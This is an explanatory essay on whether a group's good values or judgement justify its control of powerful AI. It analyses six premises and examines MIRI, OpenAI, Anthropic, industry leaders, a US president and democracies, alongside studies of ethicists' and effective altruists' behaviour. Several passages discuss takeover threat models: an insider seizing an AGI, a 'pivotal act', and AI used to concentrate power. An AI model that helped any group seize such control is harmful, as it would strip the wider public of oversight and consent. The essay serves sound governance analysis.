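# Do a group's good values or good judgement justify trusting it with powerful AI?

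## What the argument from character claims

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do most skilled mental work at least as well as people can. If one succeeds, whoever controls that AI may gain great economic, military or political power, so people have begun to argue about who that should be. One answer, the argument from character, is that a particular group should control powerful AI because its members are more benevolent or more rational than the alternatives. People have made this argument for safety-minded companies, communities devoted to clear thinking or doing good, AI researchers and whole countries.

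The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum founded in 2009, and its members study and practise clearer reasoning, with much attention to probability and the biases that distort judgement. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, in fields as different as global health and preventing human extinction. The memberships overlap heavily, though some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. People make the argument about these communities because effective altruists aim to be impartially benevolent and rationalists aim to improve their judgement, whether or not they succeed.

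### Powerful AI and degrees of control

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and worries, among other things, that a dictator or a rogue company could use it to dominate the world. The argument from character does not depend on AI this capable. Systems that only matched skilled workers, cheaply and in large numbers, would still shift considerable power towards whoever directed them.

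Control of a powerful AI system is the ability to decide what it does, who may use it and when it stops. It comes in degrees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observes that different parties hold them. A group with influence can inspect, warn and publish. A group with a veto can also block. Before a rocket launch, for example, every station answers in turn, and one "no-go" halts the launch without anybody having to win an argument. A group with sole command decides alone, and nobody outside can overrule it. Anthropic and OpenAI offered influence when they promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, since outsiders at most laboratories still cannot stop anything.

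Trusting a group with powerful AI is harder to justify the more control the group has. A group with poor judgement and a veto can delay a useful system, perhaps causing great harm, but if it has sole command it can use the system against other people.

It can also be unclear who holds control. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) recounts a dispute that began in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic ruled out two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it ordinarily reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. By multiple accounts, the US military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran despite a government-wide ban, because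 the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Neither the company nor the state had sole control. The company had a limited veto that rested on a contract, and the state could punish the company for using it but could not promptly carry out its own ban.

The argument from character assumes that the system obeys somebody. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this technical control and distinguish it from the institutional question of who gets to decide. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubts that an owner's goodwill would guarantee that their AI behaves morally, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems behave as their developers intend. If he is right, even genuinely good character could make little difference to how a group's AI behaves.

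### The words for character

Benevolence means caring about the good of others, including strangers, for their own sake. Rationality means forming accurate beliefs from evidence and choosing actions that fit one's aims. Neither quality alone is much of a reason to trust a group, because a rational group with bad aims is more dangerous than a muddled one, and a benevolent group with poor judgement can do great harm while believing it is doing right. Most versions of the argument therefore need the group to have both qualities, although the phrase "more benevolent or more rational" suggests that one is enough.

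They also need integrity, which means keeping promises, being honest and respecting limits even when doing otherwise seems to serve a good end. Integrity can conflict with benevolence. Someone who cares about strangers has a benevolent reason to break a promise if they become convinced that doing so would save many lives.

A person or group is trustworthy if they would in fact use entrusted power as promised. This differs from being trusted, which depends on other people's attitudes. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the standard account in management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It traces trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a person may deserve trust with technical analysis and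 none with an important customer. Similarly, skill at training AI models is weak evidence of skill at deciding what a society should do with them. Benevolence in this account is narrower than the kind defined above. It is goodwill towards the particular person doing the trusting, such as a mentor's towards a protégé, and a group that cares about humanity at large need not feel it towards the people in its power. Mayer and colleagues modelled one person's trust in another at work, and they did not test whether their theory extends to groups with power over strangers.

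Unlike all of these, legitimacy is a right to decide for others, which they have reason to accept whether or not the decisions are good. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe the underlying question as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Philosophers distinguish this sense of the word from a descriptive one, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and concerns only whether people believe in a ruler's right to rule. A body can be an effective authority, one that people generally obey, without being a legitimate one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. A survey showing wide public trust in an AI company would be evidence of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but would leave open whether the company has a right to decide for others.

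### The six premises

Advocates seldom write the argument out. Perhaps the plainest statement is in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, where Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who no longer accepts the argument, recalls thinking that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was to "make sure good guys got to AGI first". By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Stated in full, the argument needs six premises.

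1. Someone will control powerful AI.
2. This group's members are more benevolent or more rational than the alternatives.
3. Those traits will last once the group has power.
4. Good members will produce good decisions by the organisation.
5. Outsiders can know all this.
6. A group that meets these conditions may hold control.

Kokotajlo came to doubt premise 1, though it looks like a truism. He now thinks there is "a genuine alternative in which power never concentrates to such an extreme degree". One commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that somebody has to choose the goals and constraints that go into the first superhuman system, and that those people hold all the power whether they make the system loyal to themselves or, being nice, to humanity. This objection is strong if one system ends up far ahead of everything else and a small group sets its goals unobserved. It is much weaker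 if several systems stay roughly level, or if outsiders can see and contest the choice of goals. Bengio wants arrangements under which no single person, company or government could abuse the power of AGI, and he suggests forcing developers to accept governance by many stakeholders. Someone would still control each system under such arrangements, so premise 1 would be true in a weak sense, but nobody would have the sole control that makes the argument urgent.

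In premises 2, 3 and 4, the argument moves from people as they are now, to the same people with power, to an organisation that acts through them. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. For example, kind people can change once they hold power, and a board can make bad decisions even if its members have not changed.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook. Without it, the argument might rightly convince the group's members, who may know their own motives, but give nobody else a reason to accept it.

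The first five premises are claims of fact, but premise 6 is a moral principle. A critic can accept everything the argument says about a group's character and still reject premise 6. Abiri comes close to doing this with Anthropic. He credits the company with serious thought about the values it wants Claude to have and does not accuse it of bad faith, but he holds that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly objects that private firms now make rules with public effects, and that their claims to rightful authority stay fragile without a link to some identifiable political community. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that AI companies treat the importance of AGI as if that alone entitled them to govern it. These objections would be just as strong if the companies' staff had perfect character.

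### Better than the rivals, or good enough

The argument has an absolute version, that the group is good enough to hold control, and a comparative version, that it is only better than whoever would hold control otherwise. People shift between the two. Abiri imagines a defender of Anthropic taking the comparative line: "Someone has to decide, and Anthropic is at least deciding thoughtfully." Oliver Habryka, a critic, words the argument less favourably. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes him as worrying that the company's plan basically amounts to "we are the good guys".

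The comparative version is much easier to support, since it can be true of a deeply flawed group, but it relies on premise 1. The soberest of five drunk friends is the right choice of driver only if somebody has to drive. The comparative version also depends on which groups are compared. A company will usually look better than its most reckless competitor or a hostile dictatorship, but it may not look better than a consortium of democratic governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares possible Western projects and finds that corporate ones face significant legitimacy problems after a certain stage of development, while a project run by several democratically accountable governments faces fewer.

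### Joining a group and submitting to it

The two versions also support different conclusions. An engineer deciding where to work, or a donor deciding whom to fund, has to choose among the available groups, so "better than the rivals" may be reason enough. They can also quit or stop giving. But a claim that everyone should submit to the group's decisions applies to people who never chose the group and cannot leave. Abiri points out that a team in San Francisco settled Claude's values, while Claude operates in dozens of countries.

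If a surgeon is the best in the city, that is an excellent reason to choose her, but it gives her no right to operate on someone who has said no. Similarly, an institution can be good to have without having a right to rule. The political philosopher John Simmons makes a version of this distinction when he separates the moral justification of having states in general from the legitimacy of any actual state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

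Joseph Raz's work offers more support for the step from good judgement to a duty to obey. Under his "normal justification thesis", a person has authority over someone who would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by following their own judgement. A group would have to meet this test for each person subject to its authority, based on that person's own reasons, so a general claim to be wiser than its competitors is not enough.

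### What 80% confidence in each premise adds up to

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader gives each of the five factual premises an 80% chance of being true. If the premises were independent, so that learning the truth of one told her nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Although she finds each premise likely, she should still think that at least one is probably false. To be 80% confident in all five, she would need about 96% confidence in each. The 33% is the chance that every premise holds, which is not quite the same as the chance that things go well. A group whose character outsiders can't verify would fail premise 5 but might still use its power decently.

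The premises are not independent, though, so each step should multiply by the chance that a premise is true given that the earlier ones are. This should raise some of the chances and lower others. Mayer and colleagues hold that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately but are related. A group whose members really do have unusual integrity is more likely to stay honest in power and to build an organisation that keeps its word. If granting premise 2 raises the chances of premises 3 and 4 to 90% each, the combined chance rises to about 41%.

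Other probabilities should be lower. Kokotajlo expects that, by default, a company would keep the first AGI secret for months, with a few dozen people judging whether it was safe. That would make premise 1 true in its strongest form, but it would also make premises 3 and 5 doubtful, because outsiders could see very little and even well-meaning leaders would face new temptations. He imagines them afraid of standing trial for earlier reckless decisions and asking their AI how to avoid it. If premises 3 and 5 are each 60% likely and the rest stay at 80%, the total is about 18%. In fact, 80% confidence in each premise is compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 80%, depending on how the premises are related. The 33% figure is a poor estimate for any actual group and is best read as a warning about long chains of likely claims.

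A low figure also weakens the comparative version of the argument much less. Suppose the same exercise gives 33% for one group and 10% for the rival that would otherwise get there first. Someone who had to choose between them should probably still back the first group, while expecting it to fall short. This isn't certain, because the scores leave out how bad each failure would be, and a group that fails through indecision may be safer than one that fails by seizing a government. If dividing control among several groups is a realistic option, it should be scored and compared too.

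## Who has made the argument, and for which groups

People have made the argument from character since at least the early 2000s, for groups ranging from a team of programmers to an alliance of democracies. Nearly all begin with premise 1, that someone will control powerful AI whatever anybody does. They disagree about what makes their group fit to control it, and some try to make the group's own values matter as little as possible.

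### The Singularity Institute's small team

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, describes a private research team designing a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own code. Such a program might improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and its goals would then determine what happened to everyone. Yudkowsky (2001) therefore proposed a design for a benevolent AI, which he called a Friendly AI, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

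The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) expected little help from governments. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quotes its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The Institute relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. Hibbard called this neglect of politics a fundamental error.

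The idea that was meant to make the builders' own values matter less came in 2004. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes what a person decides from what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, while his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. A Friendly AI would work out the volition of all humanity, in roughly these steps:

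1. Model each living person well enough to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were.
2. Allow for how people would influence one another as they matured together.
3. Look for wishes that these improved people would share, and leave options open where they would differ.
4. Act on the shared wishes, including any wish to replace the whole procedure or shut it down.

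In Yudkowsky's first draft of the rules, a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%, so a simple majority would not always decide. Preventing something also took less agreement than bringing it about. Two days later he demoted these rules to suggestions, because they might make the programmers' initial choices too hard to undo.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Friendly AI programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He refused to build a bill of rights into the AI because he expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. To find rules for himself, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were competent, cautious and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. He would advise them not to build their own morality into the AI, so he resolved to follow the same advice.

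Yudkowsky wanted to limit the programmers' deliberate influence over the future to about 1.6 bits, the information in a free choice among three options (log₂ 3). The programmers could stop the system before its final start but could not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, which is one bit of information. If the first procedure failed, Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts in all.

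If all this worked, the builders' benevolence would matter much less, but their integrity would matter more, because they would have to leave a running system alone even if they disliked where it was heading. Outsiders would struggle to check that they had. The builders would also still make some large choices. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision" and that the starting procedure could have huge effects. In an online discussion around 2010, he looked favourably on giving the Institute's donors a single yes-or-no veto, perhaps weighted by the share of their income they gave. A veto is far weaker than sole command, but this one would have gone to people chosen for their commitment to the cause.

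Yudkowsky himself raises a good objection to the scheme. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He exempts the AI on the grounds that different precautions apply to machines, presumably because a machine could predict Fred far better and need not share the human urge to meddle. But Fred would have only the builders' word for that. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard complained that the new version still discounted politics in the years before such an AI existed.

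Yudkowsky argued that the Institute should build the AI itself because almost anyone else would kill everybody by accident. He worried less about terrorists than about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" with venture capital. They might train a system to make people smile, only for it to fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Without the right technical theory, their good intentions would be irrelevant. The Institute's claim to be better than its rivals (premise 2) therefore rested on ability and on what he called moral caution, the fear of being wrong that makes people build in safeguards. As far as he knew, at most one project had that caution.

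The Institute's standards for recruits were also mostly about ability. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes a recruitment page from 2003 that sought "the best True Hackers we can find", warned that places for "nongeniuses" were limited and suggested that a doctorate in AI might be worse than useless. The page also appealed to a sharp sense of "Singularity ethics", and claimed that the people the Institute would hire needed only a hint of what those ethics contained. Yudkowsky wrote the page at 24. In 2017 he stopped short of retracting it, saying he felt much as a scientist does about an old paper whose conclusions no longer look great.

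Yudkowsky still distinguished between good and bad teams. In his 2008 essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that "the good guys" can be recognised because they do not build an AI around their favourite ideas, such as libertarianism or socialism. By about 2016, though, MIRI was moving away from extrapolated volition towards a more limited AI that would carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive intervention such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system. Whoever ordered that act would be relying on their own judgement, so in this respect the newer plan required more trust in its builders.

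### OpenAI and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders also assumed that AI was inevitable, but they feared a particular rival, Google, which had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory of the time, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through the lawsuit Musk brought against OpenAI in 2024.

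In June 2015 Altman proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk agreed. The proposal is a clear example of the argument because its only safeguard was the choice of those five people. Altman did not explain why they would judge well or what would happen if they changed. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, without the five-person council.

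Musk worried about Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was the comparative version of the argument, in which OpenAI needed only to be better than Hassabis.

By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected in an email to Musk and Altman. They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". But they wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said that he did not want to control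 the final AGI, but they answered that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the process, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Sutskever and Brockman objected to what the structure would let Musk do, so they did not need to show that he was a bad man. Their worry was about domination, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power even if that person never uses it. The exchange also casts doubt on premise 5, that outsiders can know a group's character. If colleagues who had worked with both men for nearly two years could not settle whether to trust them, the public was hardly in a better position to do so. However, the objectors were members of the group, and a defender could say that their willingness to object shows that the founding team was healthy.

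Altman said in a *New Yorker* profile of October 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. That question concerns premise 6, the right to control. He proposed to answer it with representation and did not appeal to the founders' goodness. In the following years, however, OpenAI's board chose its own members.

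OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, retained part of the comparative argument. OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid unduly concentrating power. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. OpenAI thus allowed that it might not be the best group, but it would still judge who counted as value-aligned.

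Time reported that Hassabis, the man at the centre of these fears, said in February 2025 that there was probably "too much" responsibility on the people leading the technology, and that society needed to think about governing bodies. He has also advocated new international institutions through which governments would monitor AI together. Calling for limits on his own power is easy and does not prove that Musk was wrong about him, but it is some evidence that he is not set on ruling the world.

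### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained why people who worry about AI should build it. It expected rapid progress and thought that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers would need access to such systems to study those problems. Some safety techniques also work only on large models, such as having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles.

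Anthropic gave a short version of the argument in January 2026, in the constitution that sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have. It called its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

This argument is comparative and depends heavily on premise 1, because it assumes that powerful AI is "coming regardless". It also requires Anthropic's staff to be more concerned about safety than their rivals (premise 2) and the company to turn that concern into better decisions (premise 4), but it does not require the staff to be wise enough to rule anyone. The conclusion is more modest than sole control, since it concerns the influence a company at the frontier can have by doing research on the best models, setting an example that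 embarrasses its competitors and speaking to governments with some authority.

Anthropic's documents reject sole control by Anthropic. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and it lists a takeover by Anthropic employees among the catastrophes to avoid. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called it dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world. Anthropic also concedes that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

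But if the company succeeds, its influence could turn into control. A developer far enough ahead when AI starts to do most AI research might end up with much more power than it argued for, and the case for joining the race doesn't justify keeping that power.

The argument's other weakness is that it compares a frontier with Anthropic on it to the same frontier without it, when a new competitor can also make everyone go faster. *Core Views* acknowledged this risk. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research and released it only when the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. Critics within the AI safety community describe the more general mistake of treating an outcome as so inevitable that one's own contribution to it hardly counts. If several groups each build AI because they think it is coming anyway, together they make premise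 1 truer than it would have been. Defenders can reply that a race was under way before Anthropic existed and that someone less careful would have taken its place, but the second claim is hard to check because it is about what would have happened otherwise.

### Altman's appeal for trust in the whole industry

On 15 September 2026, at a software conference in San Francisco, Altman made a broader claim about AI companies in general. According to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*, he asked the public to have faith that he and his peers would "do the right thing because it's the right thing". He accepted that people were right to be afraid, but said he was "very confident" that his company and industry would get it right, and sure that they would slow down or stop if safety could not stay well ahead of capabilities.

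This is the absolute version of the argument. Altman vouched for OpenAI's rivals too, so his claim has to be that everyone at the frontier is good enough, not that OpenAI is better than the others. It also depends on premises 3 to 5: that good motives will survive competition and power, that companies will act on them, and that the public can know it. As evidence, Altman offered the companies' own sense of the "magnitude" of the task, which an insincere developer could also claim to have.

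Altman had said nearly the opposite before. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, a collection of his remarks at a Bloomberg event in June 2023, has the headline "You should not trust Sam Altman" and reports his view that control of large AI models must soon be democratised. Fortune's *What Sam Altman said about AI the day before OpenAI ousted him* (2023) quotes him as saying in November 2023 that when a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world, "maybe we do want some collective global supervision". Three weeks before the San Francisco appeal, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported his worry that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. These statements can be reconciled if he wants public trust now and public control later, but he did not say when that change should happen.

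Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, supported self-regulation the same day on different grounds, arguing that a laboratory which neglects alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) will fall behind, and that companies face large liabilities if their models cause harm. If he is right, even selfish developers would behave well, and nobody would need to trust their character. But the threat of liability covers only harms for which someone could successfully sue, and an attempt to seize power might leave no court able to enforce a judgement.

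Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted no new laws and thought that any AI company leader who lacks confidence in a product should not release it. This relies on the leader's judgement when the financial and competitive pressure to release it is strongest. Nvidia's profits depend on demand for AI chips.

Others in the industry were unconvinced. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said the day before that leaving AI totally unregulated was "rolling dice with immense risks". Patrick Hillman, an executive at the AI company Logical Intelligence, said that Silicon Valley deserved the public's scepticism, and asked developers who believe their work is dangerous to "show us what you are prepared to stop doing". Hillman's request is a reasonable test of premise 5, because giving up something valuable is harder to fake than claiming to be concerned.

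### AI researchers as a profession

Some people trust AI researchers, whichever company employs them. One participant in a 2023 online discussion argued that if the technical problems of controlling AI were solved, the people who built the first AGI would mostly be researchers at large laboratories, and that they would use it well. The participant said that being smart, conscientious and reflective enough to become a top researcher was "pretty correlated with being Good". The participant thought the researchers would more likely choose something like humanity's extrapolated volition, and did not expect them to install their chief executive as "god-emperor forever".

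The participant also believed that doing the right thing at that point would not take much goodness. If AI could make everyone rich, its controllers might give up very little by sharing the benefits, so ordinary decency could be enough. When asked for evidence, though, they offered a few anecdotal impressions and a general sense that these traits go together. They were also persuaded by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that intelligence and morality tend to go together, though only for humans and not for AI.

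Even if the correlation is real, it describes an average, and control of powerful AI might depend on the worst person with access. A profession that is admirable on the whole can therefore still need safeguards against its own members. Another participant worried that someone inside a laboratory might take control of an AGI before their colleagues noticed. If 95% of researchers would never do this, and 20 of them each had the opportunity, the chance that all 20 were safe would be 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, assuming that their characters were independent.

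Several people in the discussion doubted that researchers would be in control. One compared them to the physicists who built nuclear weapons and had little say over their use. Company leaders, politicians and customers also influence what an AI system is trained to do. The defender replied that the physicists shared the generals' aim of making the largest possible explosion and never expected to control the weapons' launch. Researchers, by contrast, would refuse to build an AI against their own interests. A critic answered that many physicists probably did expect to have influence later. This disagreement concerns premise 4, and the defender's case is weak if researchers can refuse only by quitting and their employers can replace them.

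One participant went further and thought that even a random person would probably do well with near-infinite power, because they believed that pursuing power corrupts people but having it does not. On this view almost any non-sociopath would do, so premise 2 is nearly unnecessary and the argument depends on premise 3, that good traits survive power. Someone else replied that they had more faith in a small team under an oversight committee that reported to the public.

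### A strong and smart president

Donald Trump made the argument for a political leader on 14 September 2026, the day before Altman's appeal. He wrote on his social network that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States has that "in spades" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He was answering calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk for slower development and more safeguards.

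In his post, Trump named strength and intelligence, but not benevolence or integrity. An intelligent president might judge risks well, and a strong one could stand up to powerful companies, but both qualities would be just as useful to a president with bad aims. A guardrail would have to restrain whoever held the office, and Trump's post included nothing that would do that.

In the remark, Trump relied on the law as well as his own character, writing that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* fairly points out that he left the government a role. But he refused substantially more regulation and placed unusual weight on presidential leadership. The same article contrasts him with Barack Obama, who called for concrete laws, and Kamala Harris, who wanted a federal oversight body and an international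 agreement.

The difference becomes clear when the president changes. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the AI systems will remain. Even a reader who fully accepts his view of himself has no reason to apply it to his successor, whom nobody can yet name. The claim therefore needs something like premise 3 to hold for a series of future presidents, whereas a law or an agency can stay in place under a weak or foolish president.

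### Democracies before dictatorships

The claim that democracies should lead in AI looks like the argument from character applied to whole countries. Amodei has made it often. In 2025, in remarks quoted by Time, he said that building too fast risked losing control of AI, but that if "we" did not build fast enough, "the authoritarian countries could win". His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of advanced chips, develop AI quickly and keep the key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. Altman made a similar case in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, when he wrote that the choice was between a democratic vision for AI and an authoritarian one, with no third option.

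The better versions of this claim rest on democratic institutions, not on Americans being kinder than Chinese people or reasoning more clearly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their own government's AI-enabled repression. In a democracy, voters can remove leaders, courts can overrule them and journalists can expose them. These arrangements are useful because nobody knows in advance whether a leader will be good. The argument from character would justify choosing an unusually kind dictator over a mediocre elected government, but the institutional argument would not.

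Premises 2 and 3 therefore matter much less here than they do for a company or a small team. The claim needs institutions that bind the people who direct the AI. It is weaker if a project is so secret that courts and legislators cannot see it, or if a leader can use AI in place of officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Amodei recognises this danger. He wants democracies to have powerful AI but would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people, and he lists AI companies among the groups that might seize power.

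The claim that democracies should win also leaves open who within a democracy should control powerful AI. A president, a legislature and a private company can all invoke it, as both sides could in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. The claim is a reason to prefer a democracy to a dictatorship, but a company that makes it still has to explain why its fellow citizens should let the company decide.

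## Whether any group's members are more benevolent

Each of these groups would have to satisfy premise 2, that its members are more benevolent or more rational than the alternatives. Benevolence is hard to measure because almost everyone claims to have it. Anonymous questionnaires are somewhat better evidence than public statements, because people gain little by lying in them, but people still flatter themselves. The bioethics news site BioEdge reported that professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of their students' emails answered only 64.3% of emails from researchers posing as students. Behaviour is the best evidence, particularly when it requires sacrifice, though someone who behaves well in one setting may behave badly in another.

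### Professors of ethics

Ethicists think about morality for a living, but Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, found no statistically significant difference between them and other academics on 15 of 18 measures of moral behaviour. The measures included voting records, the number of cups that audiences left behind at conferences and how often ethics books went missing from university libraries. Ethicists did worse on the library measure. Of the books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

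They then pooled 17 of the measures, giving 8,477 observations of ethicists and 9,568 of other philosophers. Ethicists broke the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and the others 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them, so any real difference on this mixture of measures is probably small. Simple pooling gives most weight to conference manners and emails, but weighting every measure equally gave a similar result (30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for the others).

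Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent a questionnaire to 980 professors, and 573 replied. The table shows some of the professors' answers beside the results of the email experiment, in which the researchers sent more than 3,000 messages to professors, including some from the survey population.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
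| Reported eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Answered emails apparently from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it the night before. On another question, 27% of ethicists reported eating no mammal meat, compared with 14% of professors outside philosophy, so some ethicists do seem to act on their view. Across all the issues, the correlation between what people thought right and what they did was about 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy. These differences were not significant.

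An earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), sets out several possibilities that such results might support or rule out. Moral reflection might improve people's behaviour, have no effect on it, or lead people to truths that they then ignore. It might also make people behave worse by helping them justify what they already wanted to do. Someone tempted to steal a library book, for example, might think up an argument that the theft is permissible. The draft calls this last possibility "toxic rationalization". The overall results don't support it, since ethicists did not behave worse on average.

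A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries reproduced the main finding on nearly every issue. The exception was vegetarianism, where the ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them.

These studies mostly concern small matters, and a person who leaves a cup behind might still refuse to help a tyrant. But they do suggest that an AI company's interest in ethics is little evidence of how its staff would behave if doing right required a sacrifice. Employing philosophers and publishing long documents about ethics shows only that the company takes moral questions seriously as intellectual questions.

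### What effective altruists report and give

Ethics professors can keep their jobs without acting on their conclusions, but effective altruists are asked to act on theirs. The movement might therefore attract people who are unusually willing to help.

Psychologists studying who finds effective altruism appealing developed two scales, each running from 1 to 7. One measures "expansive altruism", the willingness to spend one's own money or time helping others, even if they are far away and arouse little emotion. The other measures "effectiveness focus", the willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when this means turning down someone appealing. A sample of 226 effective altruists averaged 5.6 for expansive altruism and 6.0 for effectiveness focus, while Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks averaged 4.4 on both. About 81% of the effective altruists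 scored at least 5 on both scales, compared with 14% of the people recruited online.

A gap of 1.2 points on the altruism scale is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large. However, the psychologists chose questions partly because they predicted interest in effective altruism, so the test was bound to favour effective altruists somewhat. The test also relied on self-reports. The psychologists warned that it is easy to game, and that it may give higher scores to people who deceive themselves and lower scores to people who are modest or hard on themselves.

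*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) used established scales to compare 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general population with similar demographics. Both groups of altruists had more moral concern than the general population for outsiders, stigmatised people and even villains. Both also agreed more strongly that people should help wherever it does the most good, regardless of who benefits, and effective altruists agreed most strongly. The organ donors are especially good evidence that such attitudes can go with behaviour, because few people would undergo surgery for a stranger just to look kind.

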